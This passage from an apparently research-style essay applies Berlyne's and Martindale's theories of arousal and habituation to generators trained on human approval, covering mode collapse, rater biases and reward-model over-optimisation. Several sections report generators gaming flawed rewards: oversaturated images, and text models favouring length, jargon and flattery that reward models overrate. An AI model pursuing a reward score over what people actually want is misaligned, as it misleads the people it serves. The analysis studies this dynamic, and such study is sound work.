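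The paper describes an artist whose memory keeps taking in new art, but the network learned from a fixed set of paintings. It had to depart from past styles only once and never had to outdo its own earlier images. To imitate Martindale's history of art, the designers would have had to repeatedly add the network's output to the training set as a new style and retrain it.

Elgammal and colleagues tested the images on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 18 people liked CAN's images better than an ordinary GAN's, by 3.2 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. But the ordinary GAN had produced images only 64 pixels wide, against 256 for CAN. A second experiment used an ordinary GAN with the same resolution as CAN, and ten people rated each image:

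| Images | Liking | Novelty | Surprise | Ambiguity | Complexity | Share of answers crediting a human artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.13 | 3.54 | 3.34 | 75% |
| Ordinary GAN | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.18 | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.90 | 85% |
| Paintings from the Art Basel fair, 2016 | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.36 | 2.79 | 2.46 | 48% |

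People found CAN's images a little more novel and ambiguous than the ordinary GAN's, though slightly less surprising, and liked them hardly any better. They gave the Art Basel paintings the lowest scores for liking and for every collative property. Liking for the other three sets differed by only 0.15. This pattern could be the rising side and flat top of an inverted U, but the sets differ in too many other ways to be sure. The team had also left out Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which may have made that set unusually plain.

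### Two plots of liking against distance

Mohamed Elhoseiny, one of CAN's designers, worked on two later studies that plotted how much people liked images against how far the images were from the training set. Both studies reported a Wundt curve.

In *Design Inspiration from Generative Networks*, Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2018) trained 21 image generators on 4,157 pictures of clothes. Some were trained only to imitate the pictures, while others were also rewarded for shapes or textures that were hard to classify. About 90 people rated the images from each generator, with five people rating each of its 800 images. The team measured novelty by using an image-recognition network to calculate how far each image was from its ten nearest neighbours in the training set.

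That makes about 84,000 ratings, but the curve has only 21 points, one for each generator. The published averages fall into four groups by distance:

| Average distance from the training images | Number of generators | Average liking |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 to 12.9 | 4 | 3.53 |
| 13.0 to 13.4 | 10 | 3.50 |
| 13.6 to 13.9 | 5 | 3.54 |
| 14.1 to 14.2 | 2 | 3.21 |

Liking is flat until the last group, where it falls only because of two generators. An inverted U fitted to all 21 averages explains about 18 per cent of the variation, and its bend could be due to chance.

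The fall may also have nothing to do with novelty. Sbai and colleagues point out that a large distance can mean either an original design or a faulty image. The ordinary GAN's images lay farthest from the training set, though it had no reward for novelty. The two best-liked generators had such a reward and scored 3.78 and 3.72, against the ordinary GAN's 3.22. But their images lay closer to the training set, so greater novelty by this measure can't explain their popularity. People also liked the images nearest the training set best, and for the best generator these averaged 4.16.

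The second study, *Imaginative Walks* (Jha, Yi and colleagues, 2021), returned to paintings and compared seven generators, including ordinary ones, some with a reward like CAN's, and some with a new reward based on a whole batch of images. The team chose four groups of 100 images from each generator: those farthest from the training set, those nearest to it, those hardest to assign to a style, and a random sample. Five of the 341 participants rated each image.

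Jha and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to at most 28 points, from four groups of images for each of seven generators, and concluded that people prefer a moderate distance from existing art. A cubic can bend twice, so it can easily produce a peak. Their averages, however, suggest that liking simply declines with distance. Across the seven generators, liking averages 3.50 for the nearest images, 3.20 for the random ones and 3.11 for the farthest. In every generator, the nearest images were liked more than the random or farthest ones.

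This decline could be the right-hand side of an inverted U, but a preference for typical things would also explain it, without any peak. Testing images even closer to existing art, such as near-copies of the training paintings, could have helped distinguish these explanations.

The new reward made the generators' images more popular. For the newer of the two designs the team tried, average liking rose from 3.02 with the ordinary generator to 3.40 with the new reward. So a reward for departing from known styles can coincide with greater liking, even though people prefer the images closer to those styles among each generator's output. The reward may have improved the images in other ways, such as making them more coherent.

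### Improbability as a reward

Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, make the link with Berlyne more explicit. They equate the arousal potential that comes from novelty with surprise, −log P(x | M), where x is the image and M is the set of images a viewer has already seen. Nobody can list those images, so they use the generator's typical output instead. The generator produces 5,000 numerical descriptions of possible images for a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", and Song and Elgammal fit a bell-shaped distribution to them. Training then pushes the generator towards images that are improbable under that distribution.

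The objective has no peak. In one dimension, the arousal potential of an image d standard deviations from the centre is d²/2 plus a constant, so each further step of equal size adds more than the last. Moving from 2 to 3 standard deviations adds 2.5 units, while moving from 10 to 11 adds 10.5.

Song and Elgammal limit novelty separately, with what they call pullback. One part of the objective keeps the image close in meaning to the prompt. Every 25 steps, a second model that can interpret pictures also checks whether the image still shows a vehicle, and the run ends if it does not. The stopping point depends on whether the subject is recognisable, not whether people enjoy the picture. They acknowledge that rare, recognisable images can still be unappealing, and they let users steer the generator away from kinds of image that have turned out badly.

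Song and Elgammal looked for the Wundt curve by switching pullback off and training the generator on the subject "alien" in five separate runs. People rated the creativity of the images from 0 to 5. The ratings rose to about 4 as training continued, then fell to 0. Song and Elgammal think this confirms the theory, but they tested only that subject and asked about creativity instead of liking. They also plotted the ratings against the amount of training. Without pullback nothing keeps the images recognisable, so the ratings may have fallen because the pictures broke down, as they do when a generator over-optimises a flawed reward.

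Researchers have also begun to reward creativity in text. In *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025), one language model scores another's output for associative thinking, which Martindale considered the main source of new poetic ideas. On a sample of stories, the scores correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of creativity, though a story can be creative without being enjoyable. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) proposes a score that covers both value and originality, much like CAN's two signals.

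In these cases the designers still choose which qualities to reward. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) instead trains a story generator with a reward model designed to match human judgements of stories. The generator could therefore learn a preference for moderate novelty from those judgements, without a Wundt curve in its objective.

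## What the theories predict for a generator trained on approval

A generator that learns its reward from people's judgements might settle at a moderate level of stimulation, overshoot it, keep increasing stimulation as its audience habituates, or fall back on conventional work. Berlyne and Martindale never wrote about such generators, so the predictions below are new inferences from their theories. The predictions reuse the illustrative curve, on which liking peaks at 0.70 when arousal potential is 4.7, and the habituation model, in which an audience feels only the arousal potential that exceeds its habituation. Because the units are invented, only the direction and shape of each result matter.

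### Steady raters and an accurate reward

If raters' tastes stay fixed and the reward model matches their liking at every level of arousal potential, training makes a generator's outputs more stimulating if they start near 3 and calmer if they start near 7. In both cases the change stops at about 4.7, because a step in either direction would lower the score. Longer training doesn't push the outputs past this peak.

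The usual penalty for leaving the starting distribution holds the generator slightly short of the peak. In symbols, the exact solution described in the background is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) and p\*(y) are the probabilities of an output y before and after ideal training, r(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that no other distribution scores as high on the training objective as p\*, and notes that physicists call p\* the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

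If the arousal potential of the starting outputs follows a bell curve centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable level after training is about 4.1 when β is 0.1 and about 4.6 when β is 0.01.

### How small preferences narrow the output

The same formula predicts how varied the output will be. Suppose two pictures are equally probable before training and 52 people in 100 prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first picture's reward is higher by ln(52/48), or 0.08. Ideal training then makes the first picture exp(0.08/β) times as probable as the second, which is 2.2 times when β is 0.1 and about 3,000 times when β is 0.01. At the smaller β, the generator almost never makes the second picture, even though nearly half of people prefer it.

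GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With β at 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. They also show that outputs with exactly equal rewards keep their original ratio whatever the value of β, which preserves variety. But a reward model that produces finely graded scores will seldom give two different pictures exactly the same score.

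Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result in terms of votes. If a share p of the population prefers one of two outputs, that output's final probability is proportional to p₀(y) · p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the vote share to a power between 10 and 100. If both outputs start equally likely, an 80–20 split becomes about a million to one when β is 0.1, so the majority's choice appears 99.9999 per cent of the time. Training also amplifies a slight preference for one of two synonyms in this way.

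Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only opposes the collapse. The formula supports the second view. When β is 1, an 80–20 vote produces an 80–20 mixture of outputs, and the majority's preference crowds out the minority's only as the penalty weakens. But a penalty that strong also keeps the generator close to its mediocre starting point, so Slocum and colleagues propose controlling variety and closeness to the starting point separately.

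This result matters for Berlyne's curve because people's tastes differ. In the earlier experiment with computer-generated grey images, twenty people preferred simple images and ten preferred complex ones. If they all voted that way, a generator trained with β at 0.1 would make simple images about 1,000 times as often as complex ones. Its output would have narrowed without escalating. The formula applies to training that runs to completion, so developers who stop early keep more variety.

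### A peak that the votes don't cover

Now suppose that raters have compared only outputs with an arousal potential between 1 and 4. Within this range, more stimulation always pleases them more. A straight line fitted to their liking at 1, 2, 3 and 4 matches it closely, but keeps rising where real liking falls:

| Arousal potential | Real liking | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
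| 4 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 4.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| 8 | −0.18 | 1.38 |

A generator trained on this score goes past the peak into displeasure, and the penalty determines how far. If it starts from the same bell curve around 3, its average arousal potential after training is 3 + 0.18/β. This is about 21 when β is 0.01 but 4.8 when β is 0.1, so a strong penalty happens to hide the fault.

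Simple neural networks do extend trends in this way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. It showed that their predictions quickly become straight lines outside the range of their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that the proof doesn't automatically cover the smoother units in common use, although the predictions of a network built from one such type also moved towards extreme values on both sides of its data. Reward models for pictures and text are much more complicated, so it is only a plausible guess that their predictions would also follow straight lines.

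The direction of the error depends on how far up the scale the rated outputs go. If raters had also judged outputs at 5 and 6, approval would be falling at the edge of the data, and extending that trend would keep the generator away from the extremes. A few votes on overwhelming outputs could therefore prevent this kind of escalation.

New votes should also correct it afterwards. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting preferences on a text generator's latest output, refitting the reward model and training the generator again. A large, fixed reward model stood in for the human raters, so repeated exposure could not change its judgments. The gap between the refitted model's score and the judge's score shrank, and improvement levelled off after about three rounds, with slight over-optimisation remaining. Generators that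 restarted from the original model each round did best. Some that continued from an over-optimised version never recovered, so new votes may not bring back a generator that has gone past the peak.

To show that a picture generator has passed Berlyne's peak, a researcher must show that its pictures became more stimulating, as well as that its real score rose and then fell. Over-optimisation alone can produce such a rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a generator learned to answer medical questions from a reward based on a checklist. Its score on a separate, more trusted test peaked at 31.2 per cent and then declined, while its training score climbed to 72 per cent.

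### Raters who tire

Martindale's theory applies if raters habituate to the output and developers refit the reward model to the raters' latest votes. After each refit, the generator moves to 4.7 plus the raters' current habituation and stays there until the next refit, so the escalation happens in steps.

The generator's path depends on which votes train the reward model. In the table, raters gain 0.3 units of habituation per unit of arousal potential and lose 30 per cent of their habituation between rounds. With pooled votes, the reward model's target is the average of the levels of arousal potential that raters have liked best in each round so far.

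| Votes used for the reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Raters' liking in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 0.13 |
| Latest round only | 4.70 | 6.11 | 7.52 | 8.93 | 10.34 | 0.70 |
| All rounds pooled | 4.70 | 5.41 | 6.04 | 6.61 | 7.14 | 0.38 |

Training only on the latest votes leads to the escalation Martindale described. Keeping the reward fixed prevents escalation but leaves raters bored. Pooling old and new votes slows the escalation and makes the boredom milder. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling, but their judge's old votes never went out of date. If raters recover faster than they tire, escalation levels off, as in the original model, even when developers use only the latest votes.

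In all these paths, a person who tires of one output is assumed to tire of every other. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, analysed the opposite assumption for systems that recommend songs or restaurants. In their model, an item loses appeal each time a person gets it and recovers while the person gets something else. If all items have the same appeal and the same rates of tiring and recovery, the best policy is to rotate through them. For example, suppose each item starts with an appeal of 3 and loses 1 for each unit of boredom. Each showing adds one unit, and half of the total carries over to the next step. An item shown every time settles at an appeal of 2, while three items shown in rotation each settle at about 2.86.

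Rotation is drift without escalation, as when old styles are revived. The model doesn't show that rotation works better than escalation, because it includes no option to make an item more stimulating. A generator may also be unable to rotate, since it would need a record of what each person has seen. Without that record, refitting could shift all its output towards the style raters have seen least lately, then away again once they tire of it.

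### Whose boredom counts

Boredom can change the reward only if the people who vote feel it. Hired raters may judge hundreds of outputs and tire of them long before the public does. If so, the generator would escalate to suit the raters and overwhelm everyone else. On the illustrative curve, a newcomer's liking for the fifth-round output at 10.34 is −0.55, while the raters' is 0.70.

Tastes can shift within a single session of paid rating. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers rated 50 comics from five series in less than half an hour. Forty of them saw the series in rotation, and 38 saw the same comics in blocks of ten from each series. The rotation group rated the liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher on a nine-point scale. The preference for variety came from people who seldom read comics, while daily readers liked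 every series better in blocks. The groups were small, and in blocks some series came entirely at the end, when readers may have been tired of the task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all raters habituate, or that the most experienced do so fastest.

If users supply the votes, as on Arena's public leaderboard, the reward can change as a wider audience gets bored. If developers recruit new raters for every round, no rater carries boredom from one round to the next, and the output should stay near 4.7 while regular users grow tired of it. This holds only if the recruits are new to such material. People who see generated pictures every day in advertisements are already habituated to them, so replacing the raters would remove only the boredom that comes from rating.

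### Raters who prefer the typical

If the typicality theory is right, approval pulls output towards the conventional. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that people who compare texts systematically favour familiar ones, and that this bias is a major cause of mode collapse. To see how it could work, suppose that the reward contains a bonus of α · ln p₀(y), so that a text gains reward for being probable before training. Putting this bonus into the formula for p\* gives

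p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and q(y) is the rest of the reward. Let α be 0.1, and take two equally good opening lines, one of them three times as probable as the other at the start. Raters would choose the more conventional line only 53 per cent of the time. After training it is 9 times as probable as the other when β is 0.1, and about 177,000 times as probable when β is 0.01.

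Better measurement doesn't remove this bias, because the raters really do have the preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and adds that collecting more preferences doesn't help. It also reports that mode collapse is not inevitable and that some models' output is more varied than the material it should match.

Conventional output can be exciting or calm, depending on the genre. A film trailer generator would move towards the usual loud trailer, and a lullaby generator towards the usual quiet lullaby. If developers use each trained generator as the starting point for the next round, the bias towards conventional output compounds, because the outputs people preferred in the previous round are now the most typical.

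### Choosing between two things at once

Raters usually compare two outputs, which may give the more striking one an advantage it would lack if they saw it alone. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) played people two copies of the same speech recording, one 6 decibels louder. Listeners preferred the louder copy 61 per cent of the time. Five AI judges also tended to prefer it in direct comparisons, but scores for single recordings showed little of the effect. A reward model that learned the listeners' preference exactly would make the louder copy about 95 times as probable as the other when β is 0.1.

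*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast. Rewriting the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering reversed about 35 per cent of AI judges' direct comparisons but only 9 per cent of the preferences implied by separate scores. There is less evidence about people. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics, suggests that forced choices exaggerate the influence of the most noticeable feature, but it had no single-item ratings for comparison. Huo and colleagues didn't collect such ratings from their listeners either.

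In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed with each other more when they compared works than when they rated them one at a time. That agreement is an advantage of comparisons, but it doesn't prove they are the better method, since raters could agree because they all notice the same bright colours.

If raters comparing two outputs were biased towards the more striking one, the generator would settle at a higher arousal potential but would not escalate endlessly. Suppose an output gains 0.1 in appeal for each unit of arousal potential by which it exceeds its rival. The nearest peak of the reward then moves from 4.7 to about 5.2, and the generator stops there. If developers switched to having outputs rated one at a time, the output should move back towards 4.7.

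### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could tell the four cases apart by measuring arousal potential independently of the reward, first with the reward fixed and then after refitting it to votes from different groups of raters on the generator's latest output. The table assumes that the generator starts below the peak and can move back.

| Observation | Steady raters, accurate reward | Votes that miss the peak | Raters who tire | Raters who prefer the typical |
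|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues under a fixed reward | Output rises to the peak and stops | Output rises past the peak | Output stops at the level that suited the last votes | Output moves towards the conventional |
| The same raters vote again without a rest | Little change | Output falls back towards the peak | Output rises again, or levels off if raters recover quickly | Output stays conventional or becomes more so |
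| People new to such output replace the raters | Little change | Output falls back towards the peak | Escalation stops and output returns to about 4.7 | Output stays conventional if they share the same idea of what is typical |
| The old raters vote after a long rest | Little change | Output falls back towards the peak | Escalation reverses | Little change |
| Newcomers and experienced raters judge the latest output | Both like it | Both dislike it | Experienced raters like it more than newcomers do | Both find it acceptable |

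## What generators selected for approval have done, 2012 to 2026

Researchers have bred music by public vote, trained text generators on people's ratings and optimized image generators for aesthetic scores. The output changed each time, but it is hard to tell which of the four predicted cases the changes support, because the same change often fits two cases.

### Music bred by its listeners

Breeding music from listeners' ratings is the simplest test, because the ratings select the music directly, without a reward model. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) did this in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* with a program called DarwinTunes. Computer code generated each eight-second loop, and two loops could exchange code to produce offspring that resembled both, with some random mutations.

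New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes the procedure. The team started with two random loops and bred 100 generations without selection to create variety. Visitors to a website then heard loops from a population of up to 100 and rated each on a five-point scale, without seeing anyone else's ratings. Once 20 loops had ratings, the program deleted the ten least popular and paired the other ten. Each pair had four offspring, which replaced the parents and the deleted loops.

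In total, 6,931 people gave 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations. These ratings alone can't show whether the loops improved, because listeners heard each loop among others of about the same age and may have judged it against them. The team therefore drew 2,000 loops at random from all generations and asked people to rate them. In these new ratings, average appeal rose quickly over the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

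The music changed in the same way. Chords became clearer and rhythms more complex, and then both leveled off. By generation 100, both measures were already much higher than in a control population bred without ratings, so listeners' choices caused the change.

Berlyne's theory predicts a rise and then a plateau if listeners' tastes are steady and the music reaches the level they like best. But according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the loops stopped short of the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that the team estimated would appeal most.

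The team explained the plateau with the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts. When all the chosen loops have equally many offspring, it becomes

change in average appeal = (parents' average − batch average) + (offspring's average − parents' average)

Selection raises the loops' average appeal, but copying usually lowers it. If the ten chosen loops average 0.3 points above their batch and their offspring average 0.3 points below the chosen loops, appeal stays the same even though listeners keep choosing the better loops. MacCallum and colleagues found that less faithful copying explained most of the plateau. Later loops depended on good combinations, such as a tune with a bassline, and mixing could break these up. MacCallum told New Atlas that an offspring might receive two basslines or two tunes.

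The initial rise also has two possible explanations. The rhythms became more complex, which fits Berlyne's theory if the first loops were too simple to be interesting. But the chords also became clearer, which makes music easier to take in. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a review of how music evolves, notes that the loops moved towards harmonies and rhythms that people commonly find pleasing in Western pop. A preference for typical music would explain the rise equally well.

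In a published reply, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) called for research on how much cultural change comes from selection and how much from the ways people transform what they pass on. Human composers don't alter songs at random, and they can keep a good bassline with its tune. Reward training also makes non-random changes, because it adjusts a generator in whatever direction raises the score. A generator trained this way could therefore go further than the loops did, to the peak of the curve or past it.

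### Pictures bred by eye and by machine

People have bred pictures in a similar way for longer. The biologist Richard Dawkins programmed the basic method, in which a user looks at random mutations of a figure, clicks on a favourite and then sees mutations of that one. In *Aesthetic Selection and the Stochastic Basis of Art*, Dorin (2013) notes that a user's whims may lead along a winding path, which would be drift without escalation.

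Dorin also bred animated creatures that look like microbes, scanning hundreds at a time. He could easily tell interesting new creatures from those that were too similar to existing ones, too simple, tiny or huge. This fits the idea that too little novelty or complexity bores people, but it is one designer's impression.

Many such programs show at most 16 pictures at once to avoid tiring the user, so an automatic judge could save a lot of work. Krol and McCormack, in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, tested this with software that a professional artist had used to make abstract line drawings, which the artist then sold. The artist ranked 100 drawings through 1,500 pairwise comparisons. A model that can interpret pictures then compared the same drawings, after being told to judge them as an experienced art critic.

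The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80. Four older measures of complexity had much lower correlations, between 0.06 and 0.43. These low correlations don't rule out an inverted U, because a rank correlation detects only relationships that consistently rise or consistently fall.

The model's ranking matched the artist's much less closely for the best drawings. The published overlap scores imply that the two top fives shared no drawings, the top tens about one and the top twenties about nine. The sample mixed curated drawings with random ones, many of them messy, so much of the overall agreement may have come from separating good drawings from obvious failures.

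Breeding depends on which drawings the judge ranks highest. When the artist let the model choose the parents, the drawings often became too dark and dense after several generations. Instructions to avoid dense designs didn't fully solve the problem.

This resembles the predicted case in which the reward misses the peak. The model's scores were accurate for ordinary drawings, but they were also high for drawings denser than the artist liked. Mutation could also be responsible, since random settings often produced messy drawings. Krol and McCormack could separate the two explanations by breeding a population without a judge, as the DarwinTunes team did.

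### Raters who favour probable text

The best evidence that raters prefer typical work comes from text. *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The researchers then calculated each answer's probability under two base models, which had learned to imitate text but had no training on approval.

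People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, where zero means no bias.

Under the earlier formula, a bias of this kind raises an output's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.5 and the penalty β is 0.1, the power is 6, and odds of 2 to 1 between two equally good outputs become 2⁶ to 1, or 64 to 1.

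A small initial lead can then let one option dominate many others. Suppose that a generator, when asked for a character's name, initially gives one name 2 per cent of the time and each of 98 others 1 per cent of the time. After training with these values, it gives the first name about 40 per cent of the time. The resulting collection of names would not seem typical of human fiction, even though each rater only slightly preferred the more familiar name.

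Generated fiction has this kind of fault. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a definition of "slop" as wording that is orders of magnitude more common in generated text than in human writing. Such wording includes character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions.

The estimates of α don't show that the bias is strong enough to cause this, however. They are based on the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. In a text of n tokens, a bias of 0.57 on the average is a bias of only 0.57/n on the total. With β at 0.1, this changes the result greatly:

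| Length of each output | Power | What odds of 2 to 1 become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 104 to 1 |
| 5 tokens | 2.1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 2.1 to 1 |

Taken at face value, the measured bias could make a generator give nearly the same answer every time someone asks for a single name, but it would hardly change which names appear in long stories. Explaining the names in those stories would require a stronger bias, perhaps towards particular words that readers notice, or another cause.

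The preference may also be partly for better writing. Two answers can be equally correct even if one is clumsy or confusing, and base models usually assign clumsy text a low probability. To isolate the effect of typicality, researchers would have to match the answers for clarity as well as correctness.

*Verbalized Sampling* also shows that generators can still produce much of the missing variety. When asked five separate times for a joke about coffee, a generator gave the same one every time, about a coffee that was mugged. The researchers compared requests for a single text with requests for a list, and with requests for a list that included each item's probability. The table shows how varied the results were, averaged across models. Higher scores mean that the texts differed more in meaning.

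| Task | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Another language model rated the texts' quality, and on average it scored lists with probabilities at most 2.8 points out of 100 lower than single requests. Most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. When a generator writes a list, its earlier jokes are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate conversations don't share that context, so a user who is tired of the joke about the mugged coffee may get it again.

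### Other causes of narrow output

A generator's output can narrow even if nobody prefers typical work. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to how training updates the generator. An output becomes more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, multiplied by how often the generator already produces it.

Suppose a generator makes picture A 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent. A and B each get a reward of 1 and C gets nothing, so the average reward is 0.6. A and B both beat the average by 0.4, but each update is weighted by the picture's share, so A's is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B's is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A's lead over B grows although A is no better, and its larger share then brings it larger updates. The gap widens more slowly as C disappears, but it doesn't close.

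The researchers tested this on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. With standard training, the program settled on one of them. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the program learned to visit all four. No people judged the outcomes, so typicality bias couldn't have caused the collapse.

The mechanism should matter most when the penalty for leaving the starting distribution is weak or training stops early. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that, with a penalty and complete training, outputs with exactly equal rewards return to their original ratio. Typicality bias makes the rewards unequal, so its effect remains even then.

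The repeated coffee joke fits both explanations, because under either one the joke that was most common at the start would come to dominate the output. Researchers could distinguish between them by subtracting the estimated typicality bonus from the reward and training again. If the output still lost variety, the raters' taste could not be the only cause.

A third possibility is that some of the narrowing happens before anyone trains the generator on approval. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two answers, two people's answers match half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, two of its answers match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, 1.64 times as often as people's. When this ratio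 is above 1, the model's output is too narrow, and when it is below 1, the output is too varied.

On survey questions, three of the four models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before further training. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar the solutions were, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' output was more varied than people's. Training on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. The models were trained to imitate these answers, with no reward for approval, so the result doesn't show that preference training can also leave output too varied.

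In one earlier study that the paper reviews, training on human feedback reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. In another, some families of models lost the most variety while learning to imitate, and others while learning from preferences. A researcher therefore needs to measure the same generator before and after preference training to tell whether that stage narrowed its output.

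Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured models during training. They trained the models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing a different cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. Models trained by imitation soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. Training on preferences had a similar effect, and weaker penalties strengthened the effect.

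As training continued, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when asked. They mostly failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on recognition restored much of this ability without greatly changing the models' default choices.

If the same happens with artistic styles, heavy training on one style could make a generator worse at returning to others. An audience that tires of glossy fantasy pictures might then ask for plain ones and still get glossy ones. The lists of jokes suggest that the loss is often far from complete, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

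### Longer answers and more jargon

Reward models can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly four reward models favored length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one of these features and changing the rest as little as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided which answer was better.

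The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the one with lists higher in 89.5 per cent. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. For lists, they differed in only about 15 per cent of cases, so the models favoured lists mostly where people did too. Across all five features, a stronger presence of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's (0.36).

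The human choices used to train the reward models help to explain this, because they slightly favoured jargon and moderately favoured lists. In a sample of 2,500 of these choices, people preferred the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers contained it, and the answer with lists 65.5 per cent of the time when only one contained them.

Training on even an accurate reward could exaggerate these preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4 per cent preference is a difference in reward of 0.18. If the penalty β is 0.1, ideal training makes an answer with jargon about six times as probable as an answer without it that was equally likely before training. The 65.5 per cent preference for lists makes the answer with lists about 600 times as probable. A person who prefers the answer with lists about two times out of three would then get lists almost every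 time. The reward models also score jargon too highly, which would add to this effect.

The results for jargon look like an inverted U, with the rewritten answers past its peak. Ordinary answers may contain enough technical terms to sound expert, but the rewritten ones contained so many that people disliked them. In one sample answer, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A reward model trained only on ordinary answers could learn that more jargon is better.

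But people may have chosen ordinary answers with jargon for the knowledge in them, since experts use technical terms and also tend to know more. The rewritten answers added the terms without the knowledge. If so, people never liked jargon itself, and their liking doesn't peak at a moderate amount. Bharadwaj and colleagues could test this by writing each answer with several amounts of jargon and seeing whether people like a moderate amount better than none.

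Exaggerating these features does not always raise a text's arousal potential. Jargon and length probably make a text more demanding, but lists make it easier to follow and vagueness may make it duller. A generator that exaggerated all of these features might produce longer and less stimulating text.

The researchers reduced the bias by adding examples in which the exaggerated answer lost, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. This supports the earlier prediction that a few judgements on extreme outputs help a reward model learn where approval declines, although much of the disagreement remained.

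### Oversaturated pictures

Image generators give the clearest examples of over-optimisation, which can happen even with a good reward model. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scores from HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices, normally match human preference and aesthetic judgement closely.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained a generator on scores from HPSv2, a version of this reward model. The score kept rising, but at about the 160th training step the pictures' quality collapsed and their colours became severely oversaturated. With a second reward model, the collapse came later.

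This fits a missed peak better than the findings about text do, because the direction of the change is clear. Colour is one of Berlyne's psychophysical properties, and more saturated colours should have higher arousal potential. If people prefer vivid pictures to dull ones, and the training votes included few garish pictures, a reward model could learn to always score more saturated pictures higher.

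Oversaturation could also be an accident of how a reward model processes pictures, unrelated to taste. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator on preference scores, some reward models encouraged garbled lettering, which raters are unlikely to have wanted in any amount. Researchers could test whether saturation is a similar case by having people and the reward model score copies of one picture at ten levels of saturation. Under the missed-peak explanation, both scores would rise at first, and only people's would then fall.

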